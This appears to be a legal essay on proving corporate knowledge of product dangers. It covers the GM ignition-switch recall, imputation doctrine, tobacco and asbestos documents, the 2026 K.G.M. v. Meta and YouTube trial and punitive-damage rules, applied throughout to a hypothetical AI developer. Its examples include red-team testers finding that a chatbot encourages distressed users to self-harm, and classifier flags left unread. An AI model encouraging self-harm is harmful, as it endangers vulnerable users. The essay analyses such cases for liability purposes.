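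The engineers who investigated those stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags were disabled when the engine switched off, so they treated the stalls as a customer satisfaction problem and weighed repairs by cost. According to a US Department of Justice (2015) agreement with GM, the company rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Two safety executives test-drove a Cobalt in June 2005 and found that a driver's knee could switch off the engine, but GM told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue. Later that year, a senior manager had the word "stall" left out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the safety regulator's attention.

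In April 2006 the switch engineer quietly approved a stronger switch and kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why newer cars had such different accident records from older ones with apparently the same switch.

GM's lawyers had other information. In late 2005 and 2006 they received reports of deaths in crashes where airbags had failed to open. In February 2007 they received a Wisconsin state trooper's report on one such crash, which noted that the ignition seemed to have turned out of the "run" position before the car hit the trees. By 2011 outside counsel was warning that GM might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem unfixed for so long. In 2013 an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer dismantled the switches, compared them, and finally showed GM that the part had changed. The recall began ten months later, in February 2014.

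GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to act. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that the staff responsible for safety did not understand how their own cars worked and had not used helpful information in GM's own databases. His report described committee after committee passing the problem along, and the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out. Insurance Journal (2014) reported his finding that the chief executive, Mary Barra, and other top officials knew few details of the defect. GM dismissed 15 employees, according to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014).

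The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejected this account and told Valukas that he had in effect written a defence against criminal charges. It said he had left out evidence that GM's highest managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and had ignored death and injury reports dating from 2004. Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, and a year later he was one of the lawyers representing the company in the criminal settlement. These ties do not make his findings wrong, but they are a reason for caution about his finding that cleared GM's leaders.

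GM's 2009 bankruptcy meant that the Second Circuit had to decide what the company had known about the defect. A new company had bought most of the business "free and clear" of old claims. If the old company knew or should have known about the defect, it had to notify the affected owners directly, but they had received only published notices. The judges upheld a finding that it did know or should have known, and ruled that the sale could not block claims over the switch. They wrote that GM "knew that the switch was defective" when it approved it, although Valukas had traced that approval to a single engineer, and later investigators did not learn of the engineer's decision until 2013. Under imputation, an organisation can legally know a fact that people within it have been confused about for years.

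The court also had a second basis for the same result. The engineers should have followed up on the failed tests, the lawyers on the reports about airbags, and the product safety teams on how easily they could reproduce the fault. Diligently pursuing any of these leads would probably have revealed the danger, so the judges did not have to decide whether to combine what the separate groups knew.

GM seems to have had only a weak basis for arguing that the switch engineer was working against it when he concealed the new part, and later when he told its investigators that he had never changed the switch. He had learned about the faulty switch on the job, years before he hid anything, and GM kept selling the cars.

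When GM "knew" depends on the legal question. The switch engineer knew in 2002 that the part was below specification. The Second Circuit found that GM knew of the link between the switch and the airbags by May 2009 at the latest. Prosecutors chose the spring of 2012, the point from which they could show that particular employees understood the link and then kept it from the regulator. GM admitted that concealment and paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, but prosecutors charged no individual employee, as JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by then, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported at least 124.

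The agreement also assigned an outside monitor to check how well GM passed information from lawsuits to the people who decide on recalls. An AI developer has the same problem if its lawyers and support staff hear about injuries but its release managers do not.

### Testers, evaluators and users of an AI system

A red-team tester tries to provoke harmful behaviour from a model so that the developer can fix it. When a tester employed by the developer finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the finding is material to the tester's duties, so the company has actual knowledge of it from that day, even if no manager has read the report. The company can still dispute what the finding means. For example, it might argue that a failure an expert needed forty attempts to produce would never happen to an ordinary user.

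An outside contractor who tests under the developer's direction may well be the developer's agent. An evaluator that chooses its own tests and publishes its own conclusions probably is not, because agency requires the principal's control. Such an evaluator's knowledge becomes the company's only when it reaches an employee whose job is to deal with it. Some evaluators may also owe a government or another client a duty of secrecy, which would prevent their knowledge from being imputed to the developer even if they were its agents. If a developer asks an evaluator not to send results because it expects them to be bad, the issue is wilful blindness rather than imputation.

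A support worker who reads users' complaints is the company's agent, although the users are not. From a single complaint that the chatbot encouraged a suicide attempt, the company learns only that someone has made that claim. Under *Feldman*, a substantial number of such complaints can oblige the company to warn before any study confirms the link. GM received many complaints about stalling and filed them under customer satisfaction. A support team that logged reports of self-harm as "unhelpful response" would repeat GM's mistake, and its staff would still have read the reports.

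### Flags that nobody reads

Many developers run classifiers, programs that scan conversations and flag the ones that look dangerous. Suppose a classifier flags a conversation about suicide and stores the flag in a database, but no employee ever looks at it. Does the company know of the risk?

A plaintiff cannot use imputation to treat what an AI system "knows" as the company's knowledge. According to Kleinberger (2011), an agency-law textbook, a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, so there is no agent whose knowledge could be imputed to the company. *Sulyma*, the pensions case, supports the same conclusion because having access to information is not the same as being aware of it. But that case concerned a person who could have read the information, not a company that built the system.

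The closest judicial discussion is in *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract case decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written by Mr Boonen. When the program could not find enough market prices, it offered to sell the currency ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. One night in 2017, a fault at the exchange caused such a shortage, and Quoine's software bought at that price on behalf of two customers. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 knew or should have known that the buyers were mistaken.

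No human had been aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked to what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a future mistake. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. Boonen had not foreseen even the type, and Quoine lost.

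Lord Mance wrote in dissent, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have understood. Anyone who saw those prices would have realised that something had broken.

Under the majority's approach, the unread flag adds nothing to what the developer actually knows. But the people who built and run the classifier know the type of danger it looks for, and if they have tested it, they know roughly how often that danger occurs. The flag would matter much more under Lord Mance's test, which resembles constructive knowledge, because a person who read the conversation would have seen the danger at once.

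Neither opinion settles the matter for AI. The majority considered deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer specified. Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing out its rules, so their state of mind explains less about why it raises a particular flag. The trial judge in *Quoine* in effect left AI to later cases, expecting the law to develop for computers that might be said to have "a mind of their own".

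An unread flag seems better treated as a reason the company should have known of the risk than as actual knowledge. Actual knowledge usually implies that someone could have decided to act, and nobody had that chance if nobody read the flag. That the company should have known is enough for negligence or failure to warn, but not for fraud, nor for punitive damages in states that require a managing agent's own awareness. There is still a good argument for counting the flag as actual knowledge, because otherwise a company that replaced human reviewers with software could detect more risks yet legally know of fewer. DeMott's point about silent employees also applies to flags left unread in a database. The 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada raises a different problem, because OpenAI staff did review the attacker's flagged ChatGPT account.

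Whether the company should have read its flags depends heavily on how many of them are false alarms. Take the chatbot with 1 million conversations a year with distressed users, of which 200 go wrong. If a classifier catches 160 of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it produces about 1,160 flags a year, of which about one in seven is genuine. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about five working weeks. A company that left them unread would struggle to defend that as reasonable when lives were at stake.

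If the same classifier scanned a billion conversations of every kind, with the same 160 genuine cases and the same rate of false alarms, it would produce about a million flags, of which only 1 in 6,250 would be genuine. Someone who read 1,000 flags at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding even one genuine case. The company could then fairly say that it learned very little from the flags. The plaintiff's best reply would be that the company should have narrowed the search to distressed users first.

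## How internal documents and earlier incidents prove knowledge

Companies rarely admit that they knew a product was dangerous, so plaintiffs usually have to prove that knowledge from what employees wrote at the time and from earlier accidents.

Suppose a tester at a chatbot company emails her manager before the launch, reporting how often the chatbot encourages distressed users to harm themselves and recommending a delay. The company launches anyway, and a year later the family of an injured user sues. Whether a jury reads her email depends on several rules, which differ somewhat between federal and state courts.

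### From the tester's computer to the jury

A company may routinely delete old email, but once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep anything likely to be relevant. Its lawyers normally send a "litigation hold", which tells employees to stop deleting. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a sex discrimination case, the judge dated the duty to preserve evidence from four months before the employee filed an official charge, because her colleagues already expected her to sue. A letter from the family's lawyer would certainly trigger this duty for the chatbot company, which would then have to keep the user's conversations and the classifier's flags as well as the memo.

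In discovery, the family's lawyers can ask for every document about self-harm testing. Under the federal rules, the company can object that a request is disproportionate to the case, but not that the documents are embarrassing. The lawyers can then ask the tester and her manager who read the memo and what happened next. The manager's reply may matter more than the memo. It helps the company if he asked for a second test, and hurts it badly if he told her to stop putting such things in writing.

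The company may claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what junior employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The company could therefore stop the tester from revealing what she told its lawyers, but not what her tests found. Copying a lawyer into the email to her manager would not make the email privileged.

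A separate rule protects material that a company prepares for an expected lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to have lawyers commission sensitive tests. But the rule is unlikely to protect a test the company would have run anyway, even if lawyers commissioned it. Some scholars have proposed a special privilege for safety testing, but courts do not generally recognise one.

Under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege does not apply if the client used the lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. *United States v. Zolin* (1989) allows a judge to read the disputed documents privately to decide whether the exception applies, once the other side has shown some factual basis for suspecting that it does. If the chatbot company asked its lawyers whether it had to disclose the test results, that conversation is privileged, but a request for help telling parents that no such results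 existed probably is not.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but the federal rules let a plaintiff use a statement by the defendant's own employee about a matter within that employee's job. Jurors could therefore treat the memo as evidence that the chatbot encouraged self-harm. California's rule covers only employees with authority to speak for the company on the subject, who are usually senior.

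The family can also offer the memo only to show that the manager received a warning. The memo is then not hearsay, because the family is using it to prove that he read the warning, whether or not the warning was right. A customer's complaint or an outsider's research paper can be admitted for the same reason, even though neither is the company's own statement. The judge can instruct jurors to treat such a document only as proof of notice, though jurors who read that a chatbot encourages self-harm will probably find it hard to consider only who received the document.

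If the company has deleted the memo, the penalty in federal court depends on its intent. If a company loses electronic records through carelessness, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order only what is needed to repair the harm to the other side. If the company deleted the memo to keep it from the family, the judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to the company, or even enter judgment against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

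Google let employees decide which internal chats to keep, and the rest were deleted after 24 hours. In a 2023 antitrust trial over its app store, Judge James Donato told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and they found against the company.

### Earlier incidents and later repairs

Suppose the chatbot company had also received a dozen complaints before the user's injury. To use these complaints to prove that the chatbot was dangerous, the family must show that the reported incidents were substantially similar to the user's. Many courts accept less similarity if the family uses the complaints only to prove notice, because the court is then deciding whether they would have alerted a sensible company. Incidents after the injury cannot prove notice, but they may help prove that the chatbot was dangerous.

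Whether an earlier chatbot incident counts as similar would probably depend on the model version, the user's state and the length of the conversation. In a self-harm case, a complaint about bad tax advice would not count. A complaint that the previous model had encouraged self-harm is harder to classify, because the developer may have retrained the model since, but it would at least have given the developer a reason to test the new model for the same behaviour.

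A company can also point to an absence of complaints. Courts usually want some assurance that the company would have heard about any problems, which is difficult to provide if its support team records reports of problems as "unhelpful response".

Companies often fix a product after it injures someone. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using the fix to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes the point, proving that a safer design was feasible. If the chatbot company adds a self-harm safeguard a week after the injury, the family cannot cite it as an admission of fault, but they can use it to rebut a company expert who testifies that no such safeguard was possible.

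The rule covers only changes made after the plaintiff's injury. It would bar a plaintiff who crashed in 2005 from using GM's stronger ignition switch of April 2006 to prove fault, but it would not bar a plaintiff who crashed in 2007. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks will therefore have made many changes that later plaintiffs can use. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident, even when the rule excludes the repair that followed.

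California departs from the federal rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), its Supreme Court let jurors hear that the maker of an off-road vehicle had switched from an aluminium gearbox to an iron one after the plaintiff's accident. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more injuries and lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence. The exception applies to strict liability claims but not to negligence claims.

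### The asbestos and tobacco papers

Clarence Borel's widow won her case without any secret correspondence. Much more damaging evidence surfaced in other asbestos suits in 1977, in letters from the files of Sumner Simpson, former president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings and asbestos textiles. In 1935 a trade magazine asked Simpson whether it could publish an article on asbestosis. He wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that the disease should receive "the minimum of publicity".

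The letters show that senior people at two manufacturers knew about asbestosis in 1935 and wanted less discussion of it. They do not settle whether anyone then knew that insulation workers were at risk, which the manufacturers in *Beshada* denied. But they support Justice Pashman's argument in that case about the industry's influence on research.

The documents were also evidence of concealment, which let plaintiffs argue for punitive damages. Juries awarded such damages against Johns-Manville several times before the company filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing about 16,500 suits.

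Smokers first sued cigarette makers in 1954, but the companies paid them nothing for about forty years. The companies' internal documents were much less reassuring than their public statements. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading companies ran newspaper advertisements telling smokers there was no proof that smoking caused the disease. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

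Most of this became public in the 1990s, first when a paralegal leaked documents and then through a suit by the state of Minnesota. The companies withheld many documents as privileged, but the Minnesota courts applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of them.

In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler used this record to find that the tobacco companies had known for fifty years that smoking caused disease, and had lied about it. She also found that they had known nicotine was addictive, suppressed research and destroyed documents. Smokers had sought these findings for decades. Her opinion ran to more than 1,600 pages and followed a nine-month trial without a jury. The government had sued under racketeering law, so it had to prove deliberate fraud.

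The appeal court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. It doubted that a court could piece together a company's fraudulent intent from what different employees knew, but held that Judge Kessler could infer it from the knowledge of the senior people who had made or approved the statements. A memo about addiction is therefore much stronger proof of fraud if the executive who denied that cigarettes were addictive had read it.

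### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first American jury trial over social media addiction began in Los Angeles in February 2026. The plaintiff, known as Kaley or K.G.M., was 20. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that becoming addicted worsened her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) explains that Kaley's lawyers avoided it by attacking design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google, the owner of YouTube.

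In *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, Lanier (2026) described many of the exhibits to a Senate subcommittee. She had helped represent Kaley at trial, so her selection is one-sided, but it gives the exhibits' dates and wording. The table adds Kaley's approximate age because what a company learned later cannot show what it knew when she opened her accounts.

| Date | Document | Her age | What it mainly bears on |
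|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | YouTube email chain describing the goal as "viewer addiction" | 6 | Motive |
| 2015 | Meta estimate of over four million under-13s on Instagram | 9 | Knowledge of underage use |
| February 2016 | YouTube presentation on the aspiration to be "Addictive" | 10 | Motive |
| December 2018 | Meta analysis: people who joined Facebook at 11 had almost four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20 | 13 | Motive |
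| February 2020 | Email to a senior Meta executive calling its position on under-13s "just indefensible" | 14 | Knowledge of harm |
| May 2020 | Email to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objecting to cosmetic-surgery filters | 14 | Knowledge of harm |
| March 2024 | Meta's "Myst" study of about 1,000 teenagers | 18 | Whether parents can control use |

The documents about growth mainly show why the company might have ignored a warning, because a company can want children to spend hours on its app without believing that this hurts them. The February 2020 email is better evidence of knowledge, since it reads, "We know there are harms associated with pre-teen use of social media". According to Lanier, product managers objected that other issues were more important than finding underage users.

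The email about filters is ambiguous evidence of knowledge. Meta had banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in October 2019, and Zuckerberg favoured allowing them again without promoting them. A vice-president told him that one of her daughters had twice been in hospital, partly for body dysmorphia. But she predicted there would be no "hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever". Kaley's lawyers could present this as a warning to the top of the company, and Meta could present it as evidence that nobody yet knew whether the filters caused harm.

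The Myst study came too late to show what Meta knew during Kaley's childhood. Lanier told the senators that parental supervision failed, citing the finding that teenagers with more problematic use had parents who supervised them more. It is equally plausible that parents supervise more when a child is already in trouble.

Two former employees testified against Meta. Arturo Bejar, who had worked on Instagram's safety, said he took data showing harm at "staggering rates" directly to Zuckerberg, who did not reply. If jurors believed him, they could connect that knowledge to the top of the company without relying on imputation. Brian Boland, a former vice-president, testified that Zuckerberg used "lockdowns" to set urgent priorities for the whole company but never called one over user safety in Boland's eleven years there.

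Zuckerberg, who was a witness and not a defendant, testified for nearly eight hours. He repeatedly accused Kaley's lawyer of mischaracterising him and said he did not remember the context of one email after more than ten years, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Another document recommended bringing users in "as tweens". He said the lawyers had misconstrued it and it might refer to services meant for under-13s, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

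When Kaley's lawyer produced Zuckerberg's 2016 email about increasing the time people spent on Meta's apps by 12 per cent over three years, Zuckerberg replied, "we changed that", according to Good Morning America. That answer is hard to reconcile with an exhibit from late 2022, which Lanier quotes, in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, set himself a stretch goal of overtaking TikTok in time spent.

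Mosseri told the jury that some people spend more time on Instagram "than they feel good about" (Fortune, 2026). He called this "problematic use" and avoided calling it addiction. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, defended its old goal of a billion viewing hours a day. He said that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and that he regards endless scrolling as a failure because it means the recommendations are poor (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026).

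Much of the defence concerned causation, which internal documents about users in general could not settle. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Google lawyer on YouTube*, reported that Kaley had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years, and just over a minute on its endlessly scrolling short videos. Her medical records ran to about 10,000 pages, and Google's lawyer said none described an addiction to YouTube. Meta's lawyer pointed to bullying and emotional abuse.

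A psychiatrist who had treated Kaley testified that social media "played some part" but was not the main issue (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*). This testimony probably helped Kaley as much as it hurt her, since she had to prove only that the apps were a substantial factor. The companies also argued that no warning would have changed her behaviour (LexBlog).

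### What the jury decided

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to all seven questions on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), and to the same seven about YouTube. It found that each company had negligently designed or operated its platform, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It also found that each had failed to warn adequately when a reasonable platform would have done so, and that this failure contributed to the harm.

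The verdict form in the Instagram and YouTube case asked whether each company knew "or should it reasonably have known" that its design was dangerous to minors. Constructive knowledge was enough for a yes, so the answers do not show whether jurors thought anyone actually knew. Even so, news reports often said that the jury found the companies "knew" of the danger, as Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media* (2026) did.

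On a separate form, *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the jury found that Kaley had proved malice, oppression or fraud by both companies with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the other questions. When the defendant does not intend the injury, California law defines malice as despicable conduct with conscious disregard for other people's safety. Oppression also requires conscious disregard, and fraud requires deliberate deception. This finding is therefore the closest the jury came to finding actual knowledge, although jurors did not have to identify which executive had it or which document proved it.

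Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each answer. The jury split 10 to 2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9 to 3 on the amount of damages and how to divide it, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, assigning 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It then awarded $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions, bringing Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. These sums are small for such companies, but Michigan Public put the number of related suits at about 2,000.

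Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's side, quotes her ruling that substantial evidence showed Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. To rule on the motion, Kuhl had to decide whether the evidence could support the verdict, not whether she would have reached it herself.

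Meta said it expected to win on appeal because the case "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. AEI, a conservative think tank, published a similar criticism. YouTube joined Meta in appealing in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court could overturn the verdict on Section 230 or First Amendment grounds even though the evidence of knowledge was sufficient.

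### New Mexico, the states and the schools

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. State investigators had posed as children online to document sexual approaches and Meta's response. Fortune reported that the state's lawyers contrasted executives' public assurances with internal studies, and that Meta accused them of cherry-picking. Jurors also heard that Meta had encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make predators harder to investigate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026).

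In a New Mexico case against Meta, jurors deliberated for less than a day and imposed $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. Internal documents may be especially powerful in a case like this because a jury can compare them with what the company told the public at the time. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports a far larger order in a separate New Mexico case about data privacy.

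Other states had sued Meta in federal court in California, where the judge mostly refused to decide the case without a trial. In a footnote to her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, she noted that neither side had identified the specific statements behind the deception claims, and she ordered the states to do so before trial. A plaintiff who alleges deception must identify what the company told the public, even with strong evidence of what the company knew.

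Meta settled on 26 August 2026 for up to $17.1 billion. Deese (2026) counts 29 states in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counts 47, plus the District of Columbia and several territories. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta promises blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off. It presents these measures as building on its long-standing efforts to protect teenagers.

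The case settled without a finding about what Meta knew. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally stops other plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove liability for the claim it resolved, and Rule 407 would stop someone injured before the new limits took effect from citing them as proof of fault. The documents remain available, and many are public.

Proving what a company knew does not help a plaintiff who has no legal claim. In November 2026 a California appeal court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported. The districts' cases belonged to the same wave of litigation as Kaley's.

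### Whether selected messages mislead

Meta and YouTube executives testified that Kaley's lawyers had mischaracterised their documents. At least one quotation supports that complaint. In her Senate testimony, Lanier quotes an exchange between Meta employees as "IG is a drug… We're basically pushers." Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* gives a fuller version, in which the words "LOL, I mean, all social media" appear in place of her ellipsis. That version reads like a dark joke about the whole industry. A joke can still reveal what people believe, and the employee who called Instagram a drug was a senior researcher, but the exchange is weak evidence that Meta knew of a particular danger.

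At trial, a company can partly protect itself against selective quotation by insisting that jurors see the rest of a document and by producing other documents of its own. Meta's lawyer showed messages that emphasised users' well-being, but at least nine jurors still found malice, oppression or fraud.

A deeper objection is that any large company's files contain warnings about almost everything, and the one that came true looks decisive only afterwards. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), people read the same account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, compared with 57 per cent among those told that the British had won.

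In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. One group of participants decided whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against flooding, and 24 per cent said it should. Another group received the same evidence about the risk, but also learned that the city had decided against the operator and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57 per cent called the city negligent. Warning them about hindsight made no significant difference. If jurors behave the same way, many companies will lose negligence cases over decisions that most people would have considered reasonable at the time.

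The bias matters less for a claim under California's design tests, which require the jury to use hindsight anyway. It matters most for negligence, failure to warn and punitive damages, which were the issues in Kaley's case.

A memo written before the injury partly corrects for hindsight bias, because its author did not know the outcome. The tester's memo shows that someone foresaw the danger, which is better evidence of foreseeability than a juror's guess. But it does not show how many other warnings her manager received that week.

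Suppose employees raise 500 safety concerns a year and 10 turn out to be right. A manager who reads one, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance that it is right at 2 per cent. It would be unfair to say he knew of the danger. But if the injury would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so he should have paid $20,000 for a follow-up test that would have led to a fix.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a claim for punitive damages than against a claim of negligence. It is also weaker when the warning includes measurements, comes from several people or reaches someone with the power to act. The tester's memo gives a failure rate, and Bejar testified that he brought data to Zuckerberg. A company that relies on the objection should be able to produce the other 490 concerns and show that it looked into them. If it investigated none of them, the plaintiff's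 case becomes stronger.

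## How executives' knowledge raises the damages

Executives' knowledge matters mainly for punitive damages, because compensation in principle depends only on the plaintiff's loss. In some states, a plaintiff can get punitive damages from a company only by proving that somebody senior was at fault. In Florida, executives' knowledge can also raise the legal limit on punitive damages.

### California's managing agents

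Under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which means the jury must find it highly probable. A company pays punitive damages for an employee's wrongdoing only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified (later approved) the misconduct, or knew the employee was unfit and employed him in conscious disregard of other people's safety. According to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, the plaintiff must also prove ratification by clear and convincing evidence, and jurors hear about the company's finances only after they have found malice, oppression or fraud.

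Ordinary imputation is therefore not enough for punitive damages. If the tester's memo about self-harm went no higher than a team leader who had no power to delay the chatbot's launch, the injured user's family could still win compensation, but probably not punitive damages.

The leading case on who counts as a managing agent is the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). Thomas White worked in a convenience store and testified for a former manager at a hearing about unemployment benefits. The company fired him the same day. Its stated reason was that he had taken a soda in a company cup without paying. A jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. Lorraine Salla, who fired him, was in charge of eight stores and at least 65 employees.

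The justices ruled that a managing agent must have "substantial discretionary authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy", and that the power to hire and fire is not enough. Salla qualified because her superiors had left her most of the responsibility for running the stores, so a managing agent can rank well below the chief executive.

In a separate opinion, Justice Mosk discussed *Siva v. General Tire & Rubber* (1983), a case about a badly repaired tyre. The workers who repaired it were not managing agents, because nothing suggested that they could depart from the company's written standards. In Mosk's reading, the plant manager was a managing agent, because he knew how damaged the tyre was and ignored the standards, which created an "implicit local policy". An AI company's head of product who read the tester's memo and waived the company's own release criteria would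 also be a managing agent on that reading, even if the chief executive knew nothing about it.

The rule is meant to ensure that punishment falls on the guilty. A California court wrote in 1896 that making an employer pay for a worker's wickedness is "to punish a man for that of which he is not guilty". But the rule also gives managers a reason to discourage bad news, as DeMott warned in discussing silent employees. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem.

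Other states, including Pennsylvania, Oregon and Arizona, let a jury punish a company for what any employee did within the scope of the job. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Alabama award of this kind in *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip* (1991), where an insurance agent had pocketed customers' premiums. In such a state, the team leader's decision to ignore the memo could be enough for punitive damages. Nebraska does not allow punitive damages.

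### Florida's higher cap

Many states limit punitive damages, and Florida's limit depends partly on what policy-makers knew. Under section 768.73 of the Florida Statutes, which FindLaw reprints as it stood in January 2025, the ordinary maximum is three times the plaintiff's compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. The maximum rises to four times compensation or $2 million, whichever is greater, if the jury makes two findings:

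- the only motive for the misconduct was unreasonable financial gain; and
- a managing agent, director, officer or other policy-maker actually knew that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and highly likely to injure someone.

Constructive knowledge is not enough. No cap applies if the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff and did so. The chapter's official list, Florida Statutes' *Damages* (2025), still includes the section.

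| Compensation | Ordinary maximum | Maximum with both findings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| $300,000 | $900,000 | $2 million | $1.1 million |
| $3 million | $9 million | $12 million | $3 million |

For a plaintiff awarded $3 million in compensation, proving both findings therefore raises the most the company could pay in total from $12 million to $15 million. The increase is proportionally much larger for small claims.

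Proving the motive may be harder than proving the knowledge, because the misconduct must have been "motivated solely" by unreasonable financial gain. A chatbot company could say that it launched on time partly because distressed people needed the service. Florida's cap for nursing homes (*Fla. Stat. 400.0238*) requires only that the motive was "primarily" financial, so the legislature knew how to write an easier test.

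Florida also restricts repeated punishment, which could matter a great deal to an AI developer because one design decision can injure many users. If a company shows before trial that a court has already awarded punitive damages against it for the same course of conduct, later plaintiffs generally cannot get them, so much of the money may go to whoever wins first. A judge can make an exception if the earlier award was clearly too small, but must then subtract the earlier award from the new one.

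### Constitutional limits

The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages, even in states with no cap. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a doctor in Alabama sued after discovering that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The company's policy was not to mention repairs that cost less than 3 per cent of a car's price. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The Alabama Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages to $2 million, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was still "grossly excessive". It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the award and the harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct.

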